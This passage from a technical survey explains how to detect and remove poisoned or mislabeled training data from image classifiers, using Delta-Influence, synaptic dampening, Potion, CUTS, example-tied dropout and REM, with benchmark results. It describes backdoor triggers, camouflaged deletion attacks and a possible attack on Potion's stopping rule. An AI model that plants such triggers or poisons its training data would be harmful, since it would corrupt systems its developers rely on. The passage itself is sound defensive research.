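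Delta-Influence therefore makes several altered copies of the frog. Each copy gets a random label and a standard image change, such as a blur, a rotation or a shift in color. For each copy g<sub>j</sub>(t), the method computes

Δ<sub>j</sub>(z) = S(z, g<sub>j</sub>(t)) − S(z, t)

For a poisoned training image, the support falls sharply with nearly every copy, because the copy no longer pairs the trigger with the attacker's label. For a clean image, the change is usually small and varies in direction. The method flags an image if the change is below a threshold τ for nearly all copies, for example nine out of ten. Li and colleagues print the influence formula with a minus sign, which would turn these falls into rises, but they describe falls, which matches the version above.

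They tested three attacks with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The patch attack puts a BadNet trigger in the corner of the image. The hidden-pattern attack spreads a faint trigger over the whole image and changes the label. Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack, targets a single photo and leaves the training labels correct. The last column is a rough calculation from the reported recall and precision.

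| | Poisoned images | Recall | Precision | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 |
| CIFAR-10, hidden pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 600 |
| CIFAR-100, hidden pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,600 |

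After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six conditions. The next best detectors did so in three. Plain EK-FAC influence also found every hidden-pattern image in CIFAR-10, but it flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, for a precision of 2.9%.

Li and colleagues write that their method consistently has the highest precision. One exception is Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, where a detector that looks for unusual image frequencies had 10.2% precision and 93.6% recall.

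The method gets most of its recall from the random labels and most of its precision from the image changes. With random labels alone, it still found every hidden-pattern image in CIFAR-10, but precision fell to 6.3%. With image changes alone, recall fell to 26.4%.

Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only a fifth of the poisons, but removing the flagged images and retraining still made the attack fail. When Li and colleagues removed the other four fifths instead, the attack succeeded every time. They conclude that a few poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect. The comparison is not quite even, because the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images, while the other set had none. Some of those clean images may also have supported the wrong prediction, so removing them may have helped.

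Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable. On CIFAR-10, this approach found 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poisons, and the attack remained fully effective after retraining, although the approach worked on CIFAR-100. The altered training images in this attack do not look like the target photo, so having one of them gives little help in finding the rest. Li and colleagues report that a poisoned training image also works as a starting point when the same trigger appears in the training data and in the inputs the trained model receives. A developer who has a forget set but no wrong prediction to trace could therefore use the method against a simple trigger.

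Li and colleagues also tested unlearning methods that need less compute than retraining on the flagged images. Continued training on the remaining data removed the poisons' effects about as well as retraining did. SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening also removed them, but lost accuracy because some of the flagged images were clean. The bad-teacher method failed. It is surprising that continued training worked against Witches' Brew, because fine-tuning failed to remove the effects of targeted poisons in the experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues, even when every poison was known. Li and colleagues used the training settings of Goel and colleagues, which include larger steps, and they also removed many clean images. Either difference could explain the result.

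Choosing the threshold is difficult in practice. Li and colleagues tuned their detectors for the best balance between poisons found and false alarms, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. A developer with one wrong prediction does not know this, and would also have to recognize that an attack, not an ordinary mistake, caused the prediction.

### What learning theory says about detection

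A developer could also train a detector to distinguish the bad examples already found from clean ones. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the fault is well hidden. They base the warning on lower bounds in learning theory, citing Theorem 3.20 of a 2012 textbook. Their reference attributes *Foundations of Machine Learning* to Schapire and Freund, but Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar wrote it. The book does contain the kind of lower bound their argument relies on.

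The bound concerns a class of possible rules, one of which is true. The VC dimension d of the class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For any number m of labeled examples and any learning method, there is some distribution of inputs and some true rule in the class for which

error > (d − 1)/(32m) with probability at least 1/100

The proof puts most of the probability on one input and spreads the rest over d − 1 others. A small sample misses many of those inputs. Since every labeling of them is possible, no method can do better than guess their labels.

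For linear rules over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,073. With 500 examples the bound is 19%, and with 5,000 it is 1.9%. An error of 1.9% is still too high if only 1% of the data is bad, because a detector that flags nothing has an error of only 1%.

The bound proves that with few examples, no method can guarantee good detection of every manipulation a linear rule can describe, but it does not show that any particular manipulation is hard to detect. The white pixels follow a very simple rule, and a developer who suspects a small patch can search a much smaller class of rules. The number m also counts clean examples, and the developer has many more of those than bad ones.

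The bound also doesn't account for the trained model. A poisoned network has already learned the trigger, so its internal features may separate poisoned images from clean ones better than raw pixels do. In Li and colleagues' tests, a detector that clusters these features found 99.1% of the hidden-pattern images in CIFAR-10, but it flagged nearly half of the training set. Finally, the bound applies only to detection, and dampening can remove a trigger without finding the remaining poisons.

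### When the forget set is wrong

Retraining and fine-tuning tolerate false alarms (clean examples in the forget set) best, since each one only removes some clean data from training. In a test on Imagenette with about 9,500 training images, plain influence flagged roughly 3,800 to find 850 poisons, and the retrained model reached 68.7% accuracy. Delta-Influence flagged about 1,750, and the retrained model reached 79.7%. Starting from ten wrong predictions instead of one raised Delta-Influence's precision from 49% to 67% but hardly changed accuracy.

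Clean examples flagged by mistake do more harm with methods that push the model away from the forget set or shrink the parameters important to it, because these methods try to undo what the model learned from those examples. Retraining or fine-tuning is therefore the better choice when no one has reviewed the filter's list. The other methods are safer if people review the list first.

A forget set may also be unrepresentative. A filter finds the bad examples that are easiest for it to detect, so testing it on those examples overstates its recall. If loss ranking supplied the 50 known examples, it will rank them high, which doesn't show whether it can find bad examples the model has memorized more thoroughly. Auditing a small random sample avoids this problem.

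Attackers can also exploit the deletion process. In a camouflaged attack, the attacker supplies two groups of examples: poisons, and harmless-looking examples that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the developer deletes the second group at the attacker's request, which lets the poisons take effect. Exact retraining gives no protection, because the poisons remain in the training data. Developers who delete examples reported as faulty face the same risk, so they need to check each report and retest the model after a large deletion.

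*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes another attack, which makes deletion slow. The attack targets a certified unlearning method for linear models that adds up a bound on the error of every update. When the total passes a fixed limit, the noise added in training can no longer hide the error, and the developer has to retrain from scratch. With ordinary data, the method can make up to 10,000 updates before that happens. The attacker slightly changes the inputs of their own training examples, but not the labels, so that deleting them requires an unusually large update. A few such deletions can push the total past the limit, and the attacker can repeat the process through fake accounts.

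The attack matters less for corrective unlearning, because a developer who does not need a privacy certificate can ignore the limit and keep updating the model. But a large update is less accurate, so the developer should measure the model's accuracy before deciding not to retrain.

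## Weakening the parameters that carry the fault

A developer who has found 50 of 500 triggered images can edit the model's parameters directly, without further training. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced such an edit for privacy deletion. It shrinks toward zero the parameters that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. In the benchmark of Goel and colleagues, dampening was the only method that removed the trigger at α = 0.1.

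### The algorithm

The importance of a parameter θ<sub>i</sub> for a set of examples is the average squared slope of the log-probability that the model gives to their recorded labels. For the forget set F,

I<sub>F,i</sub> = average over (x, y) in F of [∂ log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θ<sub>i</sub>]²

and I<sub>D,i</sub> is the same average over the whole training set D. These averages are estimates of the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. Once a model fits its data well, they approximate the diagonal of the Hessian, but they need only ordinary gradients.

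The crudest edit would set every parameter with any importance for the forget set to zero. That would wreck the model, because most parameters have some importance for almost any image. Dampening therefore changes a parameter only if

I<sub>F,i</sub> > κ · I<sub>D,i</sub>

where κ is a threshold that the developer chooses. It then multiplies the parameter by

β = min(λ · I<sub>D,i</sub> / I<sub>F,i</sub>, 1)

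A smaller λ shrinks the parameter more, and the limit of 1 prevents any parameter from growing. Foster and colleagues used κ = 10 and λ = 1 for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets. For photographs of celebrities, whose faces are more alike than the classes in CIFAR, they used κ = 50 and λ = 0.1.

The table shows a worked example for three parameters, each with a value of 0.6, in a model trained on 50,000 images, 500 of which carry a trigger. The squared slopes are invented, κ is 10, and λ is 1.

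| | Squared slope, triggered image | Squared slope, clean image | Average over all training data | Ratio | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter A | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 69 | 0.009 |
| Parameter B | 0.0049 | 0.0004 | 0.00045 | 11 | 0.054 |
| Parameter C | 0.0036 | 0.0004 | 0.00043 | 8.3 | 0.6 |

For parameter A, the training average is 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0013. Dividing 0.09 by this average gives a ratio of 69, so β is 1/69 and the parameter shrinks almost to zero.

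B and C are nearly alike, yet B loses 91% of its value and C loses nothing. Foster and colleagues chose to shrink parameters rather than delete them so that those just above the threshold wouldn't be treated like extreme ones, but at these settings every selected parameter loses at least 90% of its value. Setting λ equal to κ removes the jump at the threshold. B would then lose 9% of its value and A 86%. Goel and colleagues included this setting among the 50 combinations they tried.

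Foster and colleagues' method removed the class "rocket" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 by changing 1.7% of the parameters. This took 120 seconds, whereas retraining took 1,805. In a similar test, calculating the parameter importances for the training data took 84% of the method's computing time. A developer can calculate these once, store them and discard the data. But the method doesn't repair accidental damage, so accuracy eventually declines if the developer keeps making edits.

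### Why a few examples can be enough

The identified fraction α does not appear in the table. If the trigger works through the same parameters in every triggered image, 50 found images give about the same I<sub>F</sub> as all 500. The training average is also the same, because it covers all the data, including any undiscovered poison. The edit therefore weakens the trigger's effect on the 450 undiscovered images and on new inputs.

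The undiscovered images are still included in the training average, which makes the trigger's parameters look useful. In the example, they are only 0.9% of the data, so they barely protect parameter A from being weakened. Retraining and fine-tuning don't dilute their effect in this way, so the model learns the trigger again.

Goel and colleagues checked whether a few parameters carry the trigger by plotting the importance ratio of every parameter. After trigger poisoning, a few outliers had ratios as high as about 800, while the highest ratio after interclass confusion was below 200. They conclude that the confusion between two classes is spread over many parameters, so no small group is worth shrinking. The trigger result fits with older defenses against triggers, which prune a small number of parameters.

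The histograms support this explanation but don't prove it. A more direct test would be to shrink only the outliers and then check whether the trigger still works. The number of bad examples may also contribute, because in CIFAR-10 the confusion test changes ten times as many labels as the trigger attack. Since the forget set is part of the training data, the ratio of the two averages cannot exceed the size of the training set divided by the size of the forget set. For 50 images out of 50,000 the limit is 1,000, but for 5,000 images it is 10, so a threshold of 10 would select nothing.

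### Potion

Dampening removed triggers but lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues suspect that much of this loss comes from parameters selected by mistake. Suppose a parameter has an importance of 0.005 for the forget set and 0.001 for the training data. The ratio between them is 5, so the method should leave the parameter unchanged. If a noisy estimate puts the training-data importance at 0.0001 instead, the ratio becomes 50, and the method shrinks a useful parameter to 2% of its value.

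They start from a later variant of dampening that measures how strongly a parameter affects the model's output instead of its loss, which makes labels unnecessary. That variant uses the slope of the squared length of the output vector f(x; θ). Potion uses the length itself:

Ω<sub>i</sub> = average over x of |∂‖f(x; θ)‖ / ∂θ<sub>i</sub>|

This change stops images with large outputs from dominating the average, because the slope of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the slope of ‖f‖. If two images have outputs of length 2 and 20, and the length has a slope of 0.1 for both, the squared version gives them slopes of 0.4 and 4, while Potion gives both 0.1. In a small simulation with random outputs, the square root, square and cube of the length all produced more extreme importances than the length itself.

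Potion also replaces the fixed threshold with a search. It keeps λ at 1 and ranks the parameters by their ratio Ω<sub>F,i</sub>/Ω<sub>D,i</sub>. The share that it changes, in percent, is

log(1 + 100s)

where s starts small and grows by 10% at each step. If s starts at 0.001, the first edit affects the top 0.1% of parameters, and after 30 steps the edit affects the top 1%. After each edit, the program measures accuracy on the forget set against the recorded labels. It stops when that accuracy has fallen to 20% of its starting value, the rule described earlier under "Choosing settings without the true labels".

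The search adds little time because the importances stay the same throughout. On CIFAR-10, computing them took just over four seconds, and each search step took about 0.2 seconds. The whole repair took 11 seconds on average, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

### Results on the white-pixel trigger

Schoepf and colleagues reused the trigger benchmark of Goel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. They also added a harder test in which the developer has found only one poisoned image.

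The table shows averages over all these conditions. "Healed" is accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained without poison.

| | Healed, α from 0.1 to 1 | Change in ordinary accuracy | Healed, one image found | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% | +0.11 |
| Dampening, settings chosen as by Goel and colleagues | 83.4% | −5.68 | 18.2% | 0 |
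| Dampening with Potion's search | 87.5% | −3.76 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Squared output length with Potion's search | 92.5% | −2.62 | 60.6% | −5.94 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 | 68.0% | −1.34 |

Compared with the original dampening, Potion cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 1.41 points and raised healing by about ten points. Its results also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2 points for healing instead of 14. Unrepaired models already score 18.2% on healing, so Potion closed about 92% of the gap to a clean model, versus about 80% for the original dampening.

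Most of the gain in healing came from the search and from measuring importance by the output. Leaving out the square added only 1.2 points of healing but halved the accuracy loss. On the larger CIFAR-100 network, the squared and unsquared versions gave nearly the same results. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that in a network with more parameters, the ones that carry the trigger are easier to isolate, and weakening a wrong one does less harm.

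With a single image, accuracy on the forget set can only be 100% or 0%, so the search stops as soon as that one prediction changes. This leaves no safety margin, which may be why the results varied by about 15 points. Doubling s at each step instead of raising it by 10% made the search overshoot more often. Healing from one image rose from 68.0% to 80.6%, but accuracy fell by about another half a point.

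Potion is still not a complete repair. When the developer has found all the poison, retraining heals 99.99% of it and Potion heals 94.5%, so retraining is the better choice if it is practical. Schoepf and colleagues also warn that even a small remaining effect is dangerous when a trigger can cause serious harm.

### What misleads the stopping rule

The rule depends on accuracy on the forget set falling sharply once the trigger stops working. In the CIFAR-10 tests, stopping at 50% or more of the starting accuracy left part of the trigger in place. Stopping below about 10% damaged the model, because the poisoned images included real airplanes.

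Schoepf and colleagues attribute this second problem mostly to the benchmark, since an attacker gains nothing by adding a trigger to an image that already has the target label. But an attacker who knows the stopping rule could benefit from doing this. If 150 of 500 triggered images are real airplanes, accuracy on a representative forget set cannot fall below 30% unless the model misclassifies some airplanes. To reach 20%, the search must make the model misclassify a third of them. The other 350 images would probably still be enough to teach the trigger. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on Potion.

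Clean images flagged by mistake cause the same trouble. Delta-Influence flagged about 2,800 CIFAR-10 images to find nearly all 500 with patch triggers, so 82% of its list was clean. A fully recovered model would still give those clean images their recorded labels. To reach the 20% target, the search would keep shrinking parameters until the model misclassified about three quarters of them. A developer who uses Potion should therefore have people review the list first, or raise the stopping point to allow for the estimated share of correct labels.

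### Faults spread over many parameters

Dampening did not reduce interclass confusion at any α in the benchmark, and Potion also does badly on it. In the REM paper, Schoepf and colleagues attribute Potion's poor results to its assumption that the fault sits in a small part of the network. Their comparison, covered in the next section, shows that Potion also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy.

The stopping rule probably makes those losses worse. A model that has lost the memorized cat and dog labels but has not learned to tell the animals apart will guess between them and match about half of the recorded labels in the forget set. That is far above the 20% target, so the search continues and damages the rest of the network.

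Random label errors are even harder to remove this way because they share no pattern, so nothing would lead the network to store them in the same parameters. Even an edit that erased every error in the forget set would leave the undiscovered ones in place. For this reason, *Potion* excluded wrong labels on unaltered images from its experiments, so its averages cover only triggers.

A result from Foster and colleagues hints at the difficulty. They used dampening to forget 100 random, correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, which also have no special pattern in common. Average accuracy on the retain set fell from 90.7% to 88.7% (standard deviation 3.4 points), while retraining gave 91.5% (standard deviation 0.1). The edited model still classified 93.6% of the removed images correctly, close to the retrained model's 94.1%. But the original model classified 95.3% of them correctly, so this measure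 could hardly show whether anything had been removed.

Dampening can sometimes correct label errors when the developer knows all of them. Schoepf and colleagues cite a case study in which an adaptive version of it worked on mislabeled records in a model that predicts late deliveries for online orders.

The effects of poisons without a visible trigger may also be spread across too many parameters for dampening to work. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried many dampening settings against their correctly labeled poisons, and none worked, even when every poisoned example was identified.

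### Larger models and other triggers

Schoepf and colleagues also tested Potion on a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection. They fine-tuned it on versions of Imagenette and the full ImageNet containing 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, and reused the CIFAR settings. Besides the white-pixel patch, they tried a faint sine wave laid over the whole image and a patch in a random corner. The table gives the share healed, averaged over the poison counts and over α from 0.1 to 1.

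| | No repair | Retraining | Potion | Potion's change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | −0.51 |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | −2.13 |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | −1.55 |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | −0.36 |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 43.9% | 65.1% | 68.0% | −0.71 |
| ImageNet, moving patch | 53.8% | 70.6% | 96.9% | −0.47 |

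The method also works on a different architecture, but it is weaker against the sine wave. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that a pattern blended into the whole image is harder to separate from the image's content than a patch. On ImageNet, Potion's lead over retraining against the sine wave was three points, far smaller than the variation between conditions. The high scores for the moving patch overstate the repair, because that attack was only partly successful and left more than half of the accuracy intact. No method removed the moving patch when the developer had found only one example.

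ImageNet has over a million training images, so even 1,000 poisons are less than 0.1% of the data. Heavier poisoning should be harder for this family of methods, because the poisoned images then make up more of the average that protects useful parameters. In the invented example, parameter A's ratio falls from 69 when 1% of the images carry the trigger to 41 at 2%, 9.6 at 10% and 4.9 at 20%, so the trigger's parameters stand out less.

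*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who no longer has the original training data and has to make new examples of the suspected fault. It names Potion, a method for repairing models with triggers, as adaptable to this setting, because such repairs tend to work about as well with new images that carry the trigger as with the original poisoned ones. Label noise is different because the model has memorized each wrong label separately, and new examples do not share those errors.

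Their own method, CUTS, works under the same restriction and does not depend on finding a few special parameters. The developer stamps the suspected trigger on a small set of new images, gives them the attacker's label, and briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, which strengthens the fault. The difference between the copy's parameters, θ<sub>worse</sub>, and the original ones then points toward the fault, and the repair moves the model the other way:

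θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − c · (θ<sub>worse</sub> − θ)

For triggers, CUTS uses the smallest c at which the model gives the attacker's label to no more than 1% of the stamped images. The stamped set should therefore exclude images that really belong to that class. Otherwise, the model would have to misclassify them to meet the threshold, as can happen with Potion's rule. Mozafari and colleagues report that CUTS nearly eliminated the triggers with little loss of accuracy, recovered much of the accuracy lost to label noise, and outperformed specialized repair methods in this setting. But the developer has to know what kind of fault to imitate. A developer who hasn't identified the trigger can't stamp it on new images, whereas dampening needs only examples that carry it.

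## Redirecting the fault into neurons that are then removed

Dampening a few parameters does not remove random label errors, because they are spread across the network. Training can instead store the errors in neurons set aside for that purpose, and deleting those neurons then removes the errors, including the ones nobody found. Example-tied dropout stores the errors in these neurons during the original training. Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), which Schoepf and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, moves them there afterwards, in a model trained in the ordinary way.

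### Example-tied dropout

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) first measured how many neurons hold a memorized label. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. A "neuron" in an image network like this is usually a channel, one of the feature detectors that make up each layer. For each image, they switched off the most important channels one at a time until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 channels on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one.

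The important channels were scattered across the layers. When the researchers reset a single layer and retrained it only on clean images, the network usually still gave the mislabeled images their wrong labels. So repairs that change only the last layers, such as EU-k and CF-k, probably leave memorized labels in place.

Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at every training step, so the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Example-tied dropout fixes the selection for each example. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, 50 shared and 50 reserved. The shared channels stay on for every image. Each training image also gets a random 10 of the reserved channels and keeps the same 10 throughout training. After training, the developer switches off all the reserved channels.

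The shared channels can learn a feature that helps with many images, such as the shape of a cat's ears, because many images update those channels in the same direction. If one cat is labeled "truck", training on the other cats counteracts that label in the shared channels. It has less effect on the mislabeled image's own combination of ten reserved channels, since another image has on average only two of them in common with it.

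Maini and colleagues tested this on three datasets with 10% random label errors. The table shows how often the network gave the mislabeled training images their wrong labels, and its accuracy on test images.

| | Wrong labels reproduced, all neurons on | Wrong labels reproduced, reserved neurons off | Test accuracy, all neurons on | Test accuracy, reserved neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
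| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Example-tied dropout needs no list of bad examples, so it works at α = 0. With ordinary dropout at a similar strength, the network still learned 99.5% of the wrong labels. However, turning off the reserved neurons in example-tied dropout lowered accuracy on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images behind this drop were unusual or ambiguous, or already had a wrong label in the original dataset. Sharing more channels reduces the drop, but the shared channels then learn more wrong labels. When the shared fraction rose from 10% to 60%, accuracy on correctly labeled images rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, and the share of wrong labels reproduced rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

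*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the idea to language models trained on short stories, some of which appeared many times. Dropping the reserved neurons raised the loss on the repeated stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. Loss on new stories was about the same as with standard training.

### Why a trigger stays behind

A detector for the white pixels in the shared channels lowers the loss on all 500 triggered images at once, and training on clean images doesn't counteract it. The network learns the trigger like any other useful feature, and the trigger remains after the developer drops the reserved channels. Schoepf and colleagues compare this to learning what a stop sign looks like. In their experiments, neither example-tied dropout nor a smaller network had any effect on triggers.

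They then trained a network in which all the corrupted images used the same reserved neurons from the start. Dropping those neurons removed the trigger too. This is only a demonstration, because the developer would have to know all the bad data before training. But it shows that a network can be made to store a fault shared by many examples in the same neurons. REM tries to do this after training, when only some of the bad examples are known.

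### The steps of REM

Suppose the developer has found 50 of the 500 triggered images. REM has four steps:

1. Add new channels with random parameters to every layer of the trained network.
2. Push the wrong labels of the 50 images out of the original channels, without using the retain set.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the training data, including the 50 known images with their wrong labels and the 450 that nobody found, so that the fault settles in the new channels.
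4. Delete the new channels, which returns the network to its original size.

Step 2 avoids the retain set because it contains the 450 undiscovered images, from which the model would relearn the trigger. The step stops when the model gives the recorded label to only 20% of the forget set, a rule that Schoepf and colleagues developed for Potion. Step 3 repairs the damage that step 2 does to accuracy on clean images.

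Step 3 depends on masks, which list the new channels each image may use. Every retained image gets its own random mask covering 20% of the new channels. All the forget-set images share one mask, so the 10 channels in it (of 50 in the example) learn the trigger thoroughly. An undiscovered triggered image shares, on average, two of its ten new channels with this mask. It therefore probably uses channels that already turn white pixels into "airplane", which lowers its loss and reduces how much it changes the original channels. Training also keeps pushing the original channels away from the forget set's wrong labels.

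Schoepf and colleagues measured this with half of the triggered images known. Before the repair, the original channels alone gave the recorded label to 99.0% of the poisoned images. After a few epochs, they did so for about 10%, while the network with the new channels switched on still gave the recorded labels. A fully healed model would also score about 10%, because some of the images really are airplanes, though the researchers describe that figure as random chance.

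*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. Its method confines what the model learns from labeled examples of an unwanted topic to designated parameters. Unlabeled text on that topic also updated mainly those parameters. This supports the idea that undiscovered bad data updates the same parameters as the known examples, although the experiment covered a broad topic, biology, and applied the method during the original training.

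Clean images also pass through the new channels, so deleting those channels could in principle remove useful features. Schoepf and colleagues argue that a trained network already has these features in its original channels, so there is no reason for them to move. The results of the main CIFAR-10 experiment fit this argument, since ordinary accuracy was 89.9% before the repair and 90.5% after REM.

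### Negative preference optimization

For step 2, Schoepf and colleagues use negative preference optimization (NPO). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for language models. They adapted a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. Let p<sub>θ</sub> be the probability that the model gives the unwanted label and p<sub>old</sub> the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes

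(2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + (p<sub>θ</sub>/p<sub>old</sub>)<sup>β</sup>)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient is the one for gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example,

w = 2p<sub>θ</sub><sup>β</sup> / (p<sub>θ</sub><sup>β</sup> + p<sub>old</sub><sup>β</sup>)

The weight NPO puts on an example's gradient starts at 1 and falls toward zero as the model forgets the example. Gradient ascent keeps the weight at 1, so it continues to apply the full gradient after the model has forgotten the label. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

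Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression on a forget set whose inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of that number. For example, if a two-class model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.98 (a score of about 3.9), 1,000 steps of size 1 take the score to about −950 with gradient ascent and about −7.6 with NPO. At −7.6 the probability is already 0.0005, so lowering the score further, as gradient ascent does, only damages the model.

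NPO was tested on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When 10% of these authors had to be forgotten, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method tested that came close enough to a retrained model on the forgotten authors while keeping most of the model's general ability. Models treated with gradient ascent often produced gibberish.

To adapt NPO to classifiers, Schoepf and colleagues replaced the two probabilities in the ratio with cross-entropy losses. The loss rises as the probability falls, so this replacement reverses the direction. Minimizing the removal formula as printed would teach the wrong labels more firmly, and minimizing the printed formula for step 3 would also raise the loss on the training data. Their description and results fit the opposite signs. With the signs corrected, step 3 minimizes

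(2/β) · log(1 + (ℓ<sub>all</sub>/ℓ<sub>all,old</sub>)<sup>β</sup>) − (2/β) · log(1 + (ℓ<sub>orig</sub>/ℓ<sub>orig,old</sub>)<sup>β</sup>)

Here ℓ<sub>all</sub> is the loss of the whole enlarged network on the full training set, and ℓ<sub>orig</sub> is the loss of the original channels alone on the forget set. The "old" values are the same losses before the repair. The first term makes the enlarged network fit all the labels, right and wrong, and the second keeps the original channels from fitting the labels known to be wrong.

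The corrected removal term is less steady than NPO. The table compares how strongly each method lowers the score of a wrong label that started at a probability of 0.98, with β = 1 and the losses computed separately for each example.

| Current probability of the wrong label | Gradient ascent | NPO | REM's formula, signs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.40 |
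| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.29 |

REM's formula pushes strongly from the start, which suits memorized labels because gradient ascent and NPO begin with almost no push on them. But its push fades much more slowly than NPO's, and its loss has no lower limit. If the experiments used this formula, the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues proved does not apply, and REM's stability in step 2 comes mainly from the stopping rule.

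### Results across three kinds of fault

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on the three faults and ten values of α described under "Retraining when only part of the bad data is known", with three random seeds. They trained every model for 40 epochs and allowed up to ten more epochs for the repair. The main experiment corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a ResNet-9 with half its usual capacity, which left room for the new channels.

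In the table, "healed" is accuracy on the corrupted training images, measured against their true labels. The score is again healed accuracy multiplied by ordinary accuracy, averaged over all faults, fractions and seeds. The last column gives the score when the original training used example-tied dropout.

| | Healed | Ordinary accuracy | Score | Score after example-tied dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
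| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 | 67.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 | 65.8 |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 49.1% | 90.7% | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7 | 59.9 |
| Bad teacher | 46.2% | 90.2% | 41.6 | 58.3 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 | 51.3 |
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 | 50.1 |

Example-tied dropout with no repair scored slightly higher than retraining. Adding it to the other methods raised all their scores, but it did not help REM on average. With it, REM healed more random errors when α was low, but ordinary accuracy was about 2.5 points lower because the network used for predictions differs from the one that training optimized.

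REM also scored highest on the other datasets. On SVHN, with a small vision transformer, it scored 73.3, followed by gradient ascent at 67.1 and NPO at 65.6. Potion ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte processor. On Imagenette, with 100 corrupted images, REM scored 61.0, SCRUB 54.5 and Potion 42.6. When the new channels made up only a tenth of the enlarged network, REM still led on Imagenette, scoring 61.4 to SCRUB's 55.0.

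With random errors on CIFAR-10 and α = 0.5, where half of the corrupted images were known, REM healed between 75% and 77% of all corrupted images, depending on the seed. If it healed about 91% of the known half, it must also have given the true label to around 60% of the unknown half. The original network may never have memorized the wrong labels of some of these images. For the others, step 2 probably disturbed the memorized labels, and the network then relearned each image's wrong label in new channels specific to that image, much as in example-tied dropout.

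### How much the new neurons contribute

Schoepf and colleagues' own tests of their method's components suggest that redirection matters less than they imply by calling it essential. The scores below are for models trained without example-tied dropout.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| NPO alone | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set, with continued pressure from NPO, no new neurons | 69.8 |
| New neurons, without continued pressure from NPO | 71.4 |
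| Full REM | 73.4 |

Most of the gain over NPO came from repairing the network on the retain set while using NPO to keep the known errors from returning. Adding new neurons raised the average score by another 3.6 points, and the two scores compared had standard errors of 1.9 and 1.4. The new neurons may help more than this on triggers at low α, where fine-tuning alone should bring the fault back. A developer who cannot enlarge the network might still get much of the benefit from the version without new neurons.

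### How universal the method is

Schoepf and colleagues describe REM as the first universal method for corrupted data. They tested it on three faults at every α from 0.1 to 1 and report that it never broke down suddenly, while every rival did in at least one condition. The range of models and data they tested is much narrower.

The main result depends on the size of the network. In a full-capacity ResNet-9, REM scored 59.7, about 14 points lower than in the half-size network, and healed 65% of the corrupted images. It still beat NPO (47.2) and gradient ascent (44.2). The larger network's score before repair was also lower, because a network with more capacity memorizes more errors. Developers usually train networks with plenty of spare capacity, so 59.7 is probably the better guide to how REM would perform in practice.

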